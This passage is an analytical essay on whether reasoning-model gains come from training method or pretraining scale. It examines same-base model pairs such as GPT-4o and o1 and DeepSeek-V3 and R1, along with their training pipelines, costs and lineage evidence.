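# Method versus scale in reasoning-model gains: the evidence from models that share a pretrained base

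## Two ways to improve a model, and pairs that change only one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which does the same. People in the field call these reasoning models. On mathematics and science questions, they did much better than the conventional models the two companies already offered, GPT-4o at OpenAI and DeepSeek-V3 at DeepSeek.

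Over 2024 and 2025, scores also rose on two tests designed to be very hard, FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects. Two obvious possible causes are that developers were training larger networks on more text and that they had found a new training method. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, attributed o1's lead over GPT-4o to the method, which it considered a major algorithmic innovation that did not need much more training compute. This argument relies on the belief that GPT-4o and o1 began as the same network and that only o1 then learned to reason at length. If so, comparing the two models comes close to isolating the effect of the method. Many readers have interpreted the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 the same way.

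### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining. The network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct tokens a little more probable. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, a network of 671 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The result, called the pretrained base, contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant that answers questions.

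Pretraining scale is the compute a developer uses for pretraining, along with the amount of text and the number of parameters. Increasing it generally produces a better model, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) attributed much of the progress before 2024 to this growth and reported that the returns had begun to diminish.

Next comes instruction tuning, which usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base on example questions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge responses, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. So the control in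 a same-base pair, the model without reasoning training, is already instruction-tuned.

Reasoning training also relies on reinforcement learning, but its main reward comes from a rule. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether, shows the mechanism in its simplest form. For each question the model generated 16 responses. A program compared the final answer of each with the known solution or, for programming tasks, ran the code against test cases. A second component of the reward checked the format. Guo and colleagues gave it the same weight as correctness, so a response earned credit both for being right and for keeping its working separate from its answer. The algorithm then scored each response against the other 15:

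Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group of 16. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and that the reward counts only correctness, as 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25, so each correct response gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, without grading the intermediate steps.

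Under this formula, if all 16 responses are wrong, every rᵢ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. So reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what the base already produces some of the time. Guo and colleagues similarly note that their own base could generate plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select because its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code.

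The method also needs answers that a machine can check quickly. According to a second essay from Epoch AI, learning by trial and error takes many reward signals, and a robot arm that needs several minutes for each attempt supplies very few, whereas a computer can check candidate proofs in parallel. Mathematics and programming therefore suit the method. The questions in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have definite answers, so they are close to the kind of task on which one would expect reasoning training to help most.

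### What a reasoning model does when it answers

A conventional model may explain its answer in a few lines, whereas a reasoning model first generates a separate passage of working, often thousands of tokens long. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1 using this passage to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct mistakes and switch approach when the current one fails. OpenAI shows users a summary of o1's working and withholds the original. A model's thinking time is the number of tokens it generates before the final answer.

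Asking older models to think step by step already helped somewhat. But Epoch AI notes that longer chains of reasoning brought sharply diminishing returns in models with only modest training after pretraining, such as the original GPT-4. Reinforcement learning made longer reasoning worthwhile. R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training, although the reward did not depend on length.

A reasoning model therefore has different parameters from its control and uses more compute on each question. OpenAI found that o1's performance improved with either more reinforcement learning in training or more thinking time at the test. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that every reasoning model they tested generated significantly more tokens than the conventional models.

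### Why successive models cannot settle the question

Write f(S, M) for the score of a model on some fixed test. S is the pretraining scale. M is the method: M = 0 for a model with ordinary instruction tuning, and M = 1 for a model that also received reasoning training. Now compare an older model with base S₁ and no reasoning training to a newer one that has a larger base S₂ and reasoning training too. The gain between them splits as follows:

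f(S₂, 1) − f(S₁, 0) = [f(S₂, 1) − f(S₁, 1)] + [f(S₁, 1) − f(S₁, 0)]

The bracket in which S changes gives the contribution of scale, and the bracket in which M changes gives the contribution of method. Both contain f(S₁, 1), the score of a reasoning model on the smaller base. If nobody built that model, its score is unknown, and the observed gain could be split between scale and method in any proportion.

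Developers had good reasons to change method and scale at once. In an interview about GPT-4.5, a very large conventional model, OpenAI's Mark Chen told Big Technology that a model cannot learn reasoning from scratch and needs knowledge to build it on, and that GPT-5 could combine the company's different lines of work. The label M can also be imprecise, because developers can train a conventional model on text that a reasoning model wrote. Epoch AI suspects that xAI did this with the conventional version of Grok-3, because it did so well on a mathematics competition. Such a model would be labeled M = 0 even though it had learned partly from a reasoning model.

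A same-base pair supplies the missing score. Both members have the same S, so the difference between them is

Δ(S) = f(S, 1) − f(S, 0)

and no scale term appears. This is the logic of a natural experiment, in which events that nobody arranged for research happen to vary one factor and hold the others still. OpenAI and DeepSeek wanted products, but in making them they may have run the comparison that a researcher would have asked for.

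GPT-4.5 offers the opposite comparison, in which S grows and M stays at 0. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations", so more than scale changed there too.

Even a perfect pair measures Δ at a single value of S. Invented numbers show why this matters:

| | No reasoning training (M = 0) | Reasoning training (M = 1) |
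|---|---|---|
| Smaller base, S₁ | 10 | 20 |
| Larger base, S₂ | 15 | 40 |

Comparing only the successive models, which score 10 and 40, shows a gain of 30 points. The new method adds 10 points in the pair on the smaller base and 25 in the pair on the larger base. Both figures are correct. They differ because, in this example, reasoning training raises scores more on a better base, roughly as Chen's remark would suggest. A pair can therefore show that the new method raised scores at a fixed scale, but not that scale had no effect. The claim that the gains came from "method, not scale" also needs evidence from the other cells of the table.

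### Four conditions for a clean reading

If the two models in a pair differ in anything besides the method, that difference also ends up in Δ(S) and looks like an effect of the method. Real pairs therefore have to meet four conditions.

1. The base is the same. If the reasoning model grew from a larger or later base, the comparison turns back into one between successive models. DeepSeek has documented its base, but outsiders have to infer OpenAI's, and Epoch AI calls GPT-4o only the "likely predecessor" of o1.

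2. Only reasoning training differs. Developers can also change the supervised examples, the human-preference training or the mix of subjects between one release and the next. Some of those changes might raise a test score without teaching the model to reason for longer.

3. Thinking time is equal or accounted for. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking time for most of the results that it set beside GPT-4o's. One can object that long thinking is the very thing the training teaches, so that equalising it would remove part of the effect. That is a fair objection, and it is why the condition asks only that the comparison account for the difference. A result should make clear how much came from a better-trained network and how much from extra compute on every question.

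4. The test treats both models alike. A test can favour one member of a pair through its choice of questions, its token limits or its grading. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has a difficulty filter, a rule that drops candidate questions which certain existing models already answer correctly, and GPT-4o was one of those models.

A pair can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so the following sections examine each one separately, starting with the base.

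### The two test sets

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, made Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed, drawn in part by a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. The public set has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice and the rest call for a short exact answer, while around 14% require the model to read an image as well as text. Phan and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to mark each final answer right or wrong against the reference answer. After an audit of the public set, the makers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the reference answers.

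Epoch AI made FrontierMath from problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones fit for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits its answer as a short Python function, and a program gives 1 point for a correct result and 0 for anything else, with no credit for the argument. In the set-up described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the model can run code while it works and has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem.

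Nearly all the problems are private, so they are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. However, OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, which matters for one of the pairs. The original version had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 338, so any FrontierMath score published in 2024 or 2025 uses the uncorrected set.

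## Whether each pair really shares a pretrained base

Developers rarely say which pretrained parameters a reasoning model started from, and a looser relationship can look like a shared base from outside. A developer may continue pretraining an old base on newer text, or pretrain a second network of the same size on nearly the same data. In the second case, the two models would cost the same and have the same knowledge but share no parameters.

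### The DeepSeek pair

DeepSeek's pair is the best documented. *DeepSeek-R1* names DeepSeek-V3-Base as the starting point of both R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek also plotted R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition throughout its reinforcement learning, so the curve begins with the base model. Because DeepSeek has released the parameters of both V3-Base and R1, outsiders can check the lineage themselves.

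V3 and R1 share a base, but V3 may already have picked up some of what reasoning training teaches, which would make it a weaker control. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 (trained it on another model's output) from an early version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on its previous model, V2.5.

### What OpenAI has said about o1

In its announcement of o1, OpenAI describes the gap to GPT-4o as an improvement in reasoning but does not say that the two models share a base. On the same page, OpenAI does state the origin of another model, the one it entered in a 2024 programming olympiad, which it made "by initializing from o1" and training further.

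In the system card, a safety report published with the full release of o1, OpenAI (2024) writes that it pretrained o1 and the smaller o1-mini on public data, including reasoning data and scientific literature, along with proprietary data from partners and datasets built in-house. That description would fit GPT-4o's base and a base trained on extra mathematics and science equally well. The card also contains the phrase "the base model remained the same", but this refers to two checkpoints (saved states) of o1 itself, a near-final one that external testers examined and the one released in December 2024, so it does not confirm that o1 shares GPT-4o's base.

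The firmer claims all come from outside OpenAI. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), published by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, states as fact that OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on GPT-4o to get o1. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reaches the same view but labels its reconstruction a best guess. SemiAnalysis may have private sources, though it cites none here. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it may rest on the same few public clues.

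### What cutoffs, prices and speeds can prove

One of those clues is the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's pretraining text ends. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems adds no information about recent events, so a reasoning model should have the same cutoff as its base. The AI Futures Project therefore considers a reasoning model very unlikely to come from a given base if their cutoffs differ.

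A matching cutoff is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a company can pretrain two separate models on the same text. Suppose the odds that two models share a base start at 1:1, and that half of all pairs of separate bases a company trains within a year have the same cutoff (both numbers are invented). A shared base makes a match nearly certain, so a match raises the odds only to about 2:1, while a mismatch would lower them almost to zero.

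GPT-4o and o1 both have a training-data cutoff in late 2023, according to *What is o3's base model?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. But a 2023 cutoff also fits GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous large model, so o1 could have been built on that instead. OpenAI could also have pretrained GPT-4o's base further on older text, such as mathematics, before reasoning training began, without changing the cutoff.

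The possibility that o1 was built on GPT-4 Turbo might not matter much for the size of the gain. In OpenAI's public *simple-evals* results, GPT-4 Turbo scores 49.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the first GPT-4o scores 49.9%. If o1 did come from GPT-4 Turbo, the claim about its lineage would be wrong, but the measured gain would change by less than a point. An unreleased, better base would be a more serious problem and would be hard to detect from public clues.

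Price is a rough guide to size, because a larger network costs more to run. OpenAI charged about six times as much per token for o1 as for GPT-4o. One commentator's essay, *How I Think OpenAI's o1 Model Works*, doubts that o1 is about six times larger, because it generates text quickly. The essay suggests instead that o1 is the same size as GPT-4o but samples several candidates and keeps the best. OpenAI may also have charged more because o1 had no rival at the time.

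Price can be a poor guide to a model's size. GPT-4.5's output tokens cost roughly 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, yet the AI Futures Project estimates that it is only about five times the size and suspects that OpenAI set the price high partly to discourage use. Even a perfect estimate of size would not show whether two models share a pretrained base, because two networks can be equally large and have entirely different parameters. Speed has the same weakness and also depends on how much hardware a company has set aside for the model at the time.

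### Do GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share a base?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a conventional model, in April 2025. Readers have often repeated the claim that OpenAI confirmed GPT-4.1 has the same base as GPT-4o. This claim comes from two sources.

One is a 2025 interview on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* with Michelle Pokrass, who led the post-training research for GPT-4.1. She said that the standard-size model was a "mid-train", or freshness update, and that the two smaller versions were new pretraining runs. TubeGraph, a site with machine-written summaries of videos, gives the same account with timestamps. Pokrass was evidently describing an existing network that OpenAI had pretrained further. She did not say that the network was GPT-4o's, but that seems the most likely candidate.

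The other source is an experiment on subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student often began to favour cats. The trait generally failed to pass between different models. One explanation is that imitating the teacher's numbers pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which transfers other behaviour only if the two networks store things in the same places, as they would if they had started from the same values. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, since each picked up animal preferences from numbers the other had written. Cloud and colleagues explained this by citing the Pokrass interview for the claim that the two models share an initialisation, which is a firmer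 claim than she made. Their result is still separate evidence that the networks are related.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper focuses on open-weight models because, it notes, OpenAI gives no details of the fine-tuning procedure it offers customers. If the effect depends on the procedure, a transfer could fail because of the fine-tuning even when two models share a base. A successful transfer between two separately released models still suggests that they share a base, but nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly what produced it.

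Two models can also be related without sharing a pretrained base. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives GPT-4.1 a "refreshed knowledge cutoff of June 2024", so it was trained on months of text that GPT-4o's first base had never seen. The AI Futures Project argues that a base with enough new pretraining to move its cutoff is effectively a new base. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o therefore most likely have a common ancestor but different pretrained bases. The trait experiment cannot distinguish a common ancestor from a shared base, since it gave a positive result for a pair in which, according to Pokrass, OpenAI had continued the pretraining.

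### The dispute over o3

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. In February 2025 it said it would not release o3 separately, but in April it released a model under that name. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the public o3 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. Much of the disagreement about "o3's base" comes from treating the December and April versions as one model.

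The case that o3 was built on GPT-4o began with o3-mini, which has the same late-2023 cutoff as GPT-4o and o1. *What is o3's base model?* took this as strong evidence about the full o3 and added that a much larger base should have produced a stronger model. It tentatively suggested that the base was a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had fine-tuned on o1's output. OpenAI's February 2025 paper on programming contests points the same way. It attributed o3's improvement over o1 to further reinforcement learning and treated contests from late 2023 onward as later than o3's training data.

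SemiAnalysis made the broadest claim a year later. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove its progress for 18 months.

A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that o3-mini might have a separate lineage, for instance if OpenAI had distilled the full o3 into an older small model. The reader said in advance that a knowledge cutoff later than 2023 for the full o3 would be convincing evidence against GPT-4o as its base. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 has a cutoff of June 2024, the same as GPT-4.1's.

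The AI Futures Project therefore thinks there were two o3 models, with the December one built on GPT-4o and the April one on GPT-4.1. It says the December model used about 100 times as much compute on ARC-AGI as the April one and was too expensive to sell, so OpenAI later gave reasoning training to the cheaper GPT-4.1 and reused the name. It also considered GPT-4.5 as the base of the December model, but thought this less likely because reasoning training on such a large model would have needed a lot of compute in a short time. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o and o3 probably the most speculative of its OpenAI pairs. It thinks it very possible that the base was GPT-4.1, but still finds GPT-4o plausible.

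If GPT-4.1 is a further-pretrained GPT-4o, the two camps are closer than they seem. Kourabi and Patel could be right that the released o3 descends from GPT-4o, and the AI Futures Project could be right that it descends from GPT-4.1. For measuring the effect of reasoning training, however, the nearest ancestor is the one that counts. In *simple-evals* the released o3 scores 82.8% on GPQA, against 66.3% for GPT-4.1 and 49.9% for the first GPT-4o. Half of the 33-point gap between that GPT-4o and o3 was already there in GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Nor is the base the only thing that changed after o1, since OpenAI also scaled up reasoning training about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*

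Outsiders are no more able to identify the base of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Before its release, the AI Futures Project expected it to be GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size, with reasoning training added. Kourabi and Patel later said it was built on GPT-4o. The AI Futures Project estimates that these bases differ in size by a factor of about five, and neither account cites OpenAI. If Kourabi and Patel were right, o1, o3 and GPT-5 would be a series of reasoning models on one base. That would be far more informative than any single pair, so it is worth having better evidence for the shared base before using the series.

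### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 as one model with two modes, standard and "extended thinking". Epoch AI pairs it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but admits that this is guesswork. The pairing rests on a sentence in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* that describes the model in standard mode as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". That could mean 3.7 was developed from 3.5, or it could just as well be telling customers which model to replace. The Decoder made the link sound firmer in *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model*, writing that the new model "builds on" an upgraded 3.5.

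Claude 3.7 Sonnet's price is consistent with Epoch AI's reading. Maginative's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reported that the price was unchanged at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which suggests a network of about the same size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a later training cutoff than the control Epoch AI chose, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the newer model's cutoff at the end of October 2024, and Willison's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* also gives October 2024. A model on sale that month cannot have learned from text written at the end of it, so Anthropic either continued pretraining the old base or trained a new one. Anthropic has not disclosed the architecture, parameter count or training method, so there is little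 other evidence.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two modes certainly share a pretrained base, because they use the same parameters. The difference between them shows what longer thinking adds at test time, but not what reasoning training added, because the ordinary mode has had that training too.

### Which GPT-4o?

Even if it is correct that o1 "came from GPT-4o", the statement doesn't specify which version. OpenAI released dated versions of GPT-4o in May, August and November 2024, and Patel and Kourabi write that by mid-2025 OpenAI had updated the model so often that it was no longer the one first released. DeepSeek also continued reinforcement learning on R1 after its release and published the result under the same name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in two versions, in June and October 2024, and some users call the second one 3.6.

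The November GPT-4o may have a different pretrained base from the August version. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Between the two versions, scores fell from 51% to 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and from 78% to 69% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The November version was also more than twice as fast, at about 180 tokens a second against 80. Digital Trends' *Analysis suggests OpenAI flagship model only performs like the mini version* reports that these results led Artificial Analysis to ask whether OpenAI had swapped in a smaller model. The company noted that OpenAI's models usually run fast on launch day, but said it had never before seen a twofold difference.

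Other testers found a smaller drop or hardly any. In OpenAI's own *simple-evals*, the November version scores 7 points below the August one on both GPQA and MATH. Epoch AI's current figures for GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH barely separate the versions. Its *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* lists 48% and 50%, *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* 49% and 53%, and *GPT-4o (May 2024)* 49% and 51%. Epoch AI's essay charts the November version against o1, with a note that the May and August versions both score around 49% on the same two tests, which sounds like a warning that the versions differ.

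If the November model really is smaller, it has a different base from the earlier versions and probably from o1, which OpenAI had first shown ten weeks before. A comparison with it would then credit reasoning training with a gap that OpenAI opened by shrinking the control. On OpenAI's figures, the choice of control changes the measured gain on GPQA as follows:

| Control | Control's score (%) | Gain to o1, at 75.7% (points) | Gain to released o3, at 82.8% (points) |
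|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49.9 | 25.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 53.1 | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 46.0 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 66.3 | – | 16.5 |

Using the November version of GPT-4o as the control instead of the August version makes o1's gain almost a third larger. The gain remains with every version of GPT-4o, which supports the conclusion that reasoning training helped. For o3, the choice between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as the control matters much more.

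Test conditions can shift the gain as much as the version of GPT-4o does. OpenAI's announcement of o1 reports MATH scores of 60.3% for GPT-4o and 94.8% for o1, a gap of 34.5 points. In *simple-evals* the gap is about 20 points with the May or August version of GPT-4o and 28 with the November one. OpenAI switched to a 500-question version of MATH for models from o1 onward, so the repository's scores for o1 and the older GPT-4o are not from the same set of questions. A careful comparison has to state which dated version of GPT-4o is the control and use one tester's results for both models.

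The final table grades each lineage claim. "Documented" means the developer names the base. "Probable" and "plausible" mean the evidence is indirect, and "doubtful" means some evidence counts against the claim.

| Pair | Source of the lineage claim | Confidence in a shared base |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 or R1-Zero | DeepSeek's own account in *DeepSeek-R1* | Documented |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Epoch AI, Patel and Kourabi, AI Futures Project; matching cutoffs | Probable, but the exact checkpoint is unknown |
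| GPT-4o and the December 2024 o3 | AI Futures Project; OpenAI's remarks on o3's training | Plausible |
| GPT-4o and the April 2025 o3 | Kourabi and Patel | Doubtful, though a common ancestor is plausible |
| GPT-4.1 and the April 2025 o3 | AI Futures Project; matching cutoffs | Probable |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Kourabi and Patel | Doubtful; outside accounts conflict |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Epoch AI's reading of one sentence from Anthropic | Doubtful; the cutoff implies at least some further pretraining |

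## What changes between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

V3 and R1 share a base, but a clean comparison also requires that they differ only in reasoning training. DeepSeek has described its training in enough detail for outsiders to check this, and the pair does not fully meet the condition. R1's reasoning training was a sequence of quite different steps, some without reinforcement learning, and V3 had already received a small amount of the same kind of training.

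### The R1-Zero run

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied one procedure to V3-Base: group relative policy optimization, the algorithm that scores each response against the rest of its group. At each step DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, then adjusted the network to increase the average, over those responses, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·KL

Aᵢ is the group-relative score of response i. ρᵢ is the response's probability under the updated network divided by its probability when it was sampled. A good response raises the total as it becomes more probable, but only until ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε. This limit keeps one batch from changing the network too much. KL measures how far the network's output has moved from that of a reference copy, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, sets the weight of the penalty on that movement. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the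 current network every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the network's drift from V3-Base without limiting how far it could go.

The training questions in *DeepSeek-R1* consist of about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The mix resembles the tests later used to compare the models, such as GPQA and FrontierMath.

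The model generated about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Most of the improvement was on harder problems. On the easier levels of MATH, accuracy reached 90 to 95% early in the run and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to about 90%.

Until step 8,200, DeepSeek cut off any response at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer earns no credit for correctness, so the lower limit had presumably been training the network to avoid very long attempts. R1-Zero scored the same 77.9% in DeepSeek's final tests, which capped output at 32,768 tokens, so the higher limit seems to have helped mainly by changing what the network learned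 rather than by allowing longer answers at test time.

The limit also complicates DeepSeek's most quoted observation about this run. The word "wait", which often marks where the model goes back over its working, was nearly absent early on and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model developing a new strategy by itself, but the change came at about the time DeepSeek's engineers doubled the model's output limit.

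### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. Its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and it did badly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek did not repair it by training it further. It went back to V3-Base and used R1-Zero as a source of training text, in four stages:

1. Cold start. R1-Zero answered several thousand questions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and readable responses. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a conversational, first-person style. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the result to get a checkpoint it calls Dev1.

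2. First reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained Dev1 much as it had trained R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.

3. Large supervised stage. Dev2 answered a much larger set of questions, and DeepSeek again kept only the correct responses. It added material unrelated to reasoning, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on all 804,745 samples to get Dev3. Of these samples, 395,285 were mathematics and 211,129 were programming.

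4. Second reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained Dev3 for 1,700 steps to get R1. It rewarded correct answers and, in the last 400 steps only, also used reward models that score helpfulness and safety. It kept that part short because, with more of it, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

The large supervised stage started again from V3-Base rather than from Dev2. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of how R1 reasons, describes the pipeline the same way. R1's parameters therefore never went through the R1-Zero run or the first round of reinforcement learning, and those runs affected R1 only through text used in its training.

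DeepSeek tested every checkpoint, and the table below gives results as percentages. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge replies to ordinary requests.

| Checkpoint | Last training stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
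| Dev1 | Cold-start examples on V3-Base | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 supervised samples on V3-Base | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

Dev1 is V3-Base trained on a few thousand worked examples. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of the R1-Zero run. Learning to imitate a few thousand good solutions raised its score by about 43 points, and the first round of reinforcement learning added another 15. DeepSeek describes Dev1 as a partial step back from R1-Zero and attributes this to the small number of cold-start examples, but Dev1 is not a later version of R1-Zero.

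Dev3 is more surprising, because it scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, although its parameters had undergone no reinforcement learning since V3-Base. The supervised samples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03% of DeepSeek's pretraining text. For this pair it makes more sense to treat the whole pipeline as reasoning training, although Epoch AI suggests that R1's supervised fine-tuning might not count. That fine-tuning gave the final network most of its reasoning ability, and the samples came from a model that had learned to write them through reinforcement learning.

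The second round of reinforcement learning mostly affected ordinary conversation, raising the AlpacaEval score by 25 points. The AIME score rose by 1.7 points, about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

Turning R1-Zero into R1, a usable product, also lowered some scores. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, higher than any later checkpoint and 4.3 points above R1. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 78.8%. R1 did better on programming, leading by 16 points on LiveCodeBench. The size of the "reasoning gain" therefore depends on which of the two models is compared with DeepSeek-V3.

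### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours. Creating the supervised data took another 5,000 GPU hours, and training R1 took 41,000. The total is 147,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek estimates cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

For V3, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining and 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle. All the reasoning training therefore took about 5.5% as many GPU hours as pretraining. This fits Epoch AI's rough estimate that the reasoning models it studied probably used less than 20% more training compute than their controls. Building R1 for $294,000 also required already having a base model that cost over $5 million.

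DeepSeek's total for V3 excludes earlier research and test runs, and its H800 total for R1 excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used a different type of chip. Even so, the totals would have to be wrong by a very large factor for R1's reasoning training to have used as much compute as another pretraining run.

DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training and about 29 times as many for the work that led to R1. The two models therefore differ in both the amount of compute DeepSeek used after pretraining and how it used that compute.

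### V3 had a head start

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million supervised examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage used the same group-relative algorithm as R1-Zero and, wherever possible, the same kind of rule-based reward. V3 had therefore received some reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is the main component of reasoning training.

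*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also confirms Epoch AI's claim that V3 learned from an R1 model. DeepSeek used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to help generate V3's supervised examples in mathematics, programming and logic. That model's responses were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek did not use them directly. It first trained expert models for particular subjects on a mixture of R1's responses and conventional ones, then gave them hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. The experts wrote solutions, and DeepSeek selected the best for V3, aiming to keep much of R1's accuracy while keeping V3's answers short.

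Epoch AI also claims that the internal R1 was built on V2.5, DeepSeek's previous model. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. V2.5 has 236 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-R1* mentions successful reinforcement learning on a model of about 230 billion. The internal R1's base hardly matters for comparing V3 with R1, because V3 learned from a reasoning model either way.

DeepSeek tested this kind of distillation on V2.5. The model scored 74.6% on a 500-question version of MATH when trained on ordinary short solutions and 83.2% when trained on the experts' solutions. On LiveCodeBench the score rose from 31.1% to 37.4%. The average answer on MATH grew from 769 tokens to 1,510, so the distilled model had also learned, to some extent, to reason at greater length. DeepSeek credits the same technique for V3's lead over other conventional models in mathematics.

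### Which way the faults push the gain

The gain that people usually quote is R1's score minus V3's. It is linked to the gain of R1-Zero over V3-Base by an identity:

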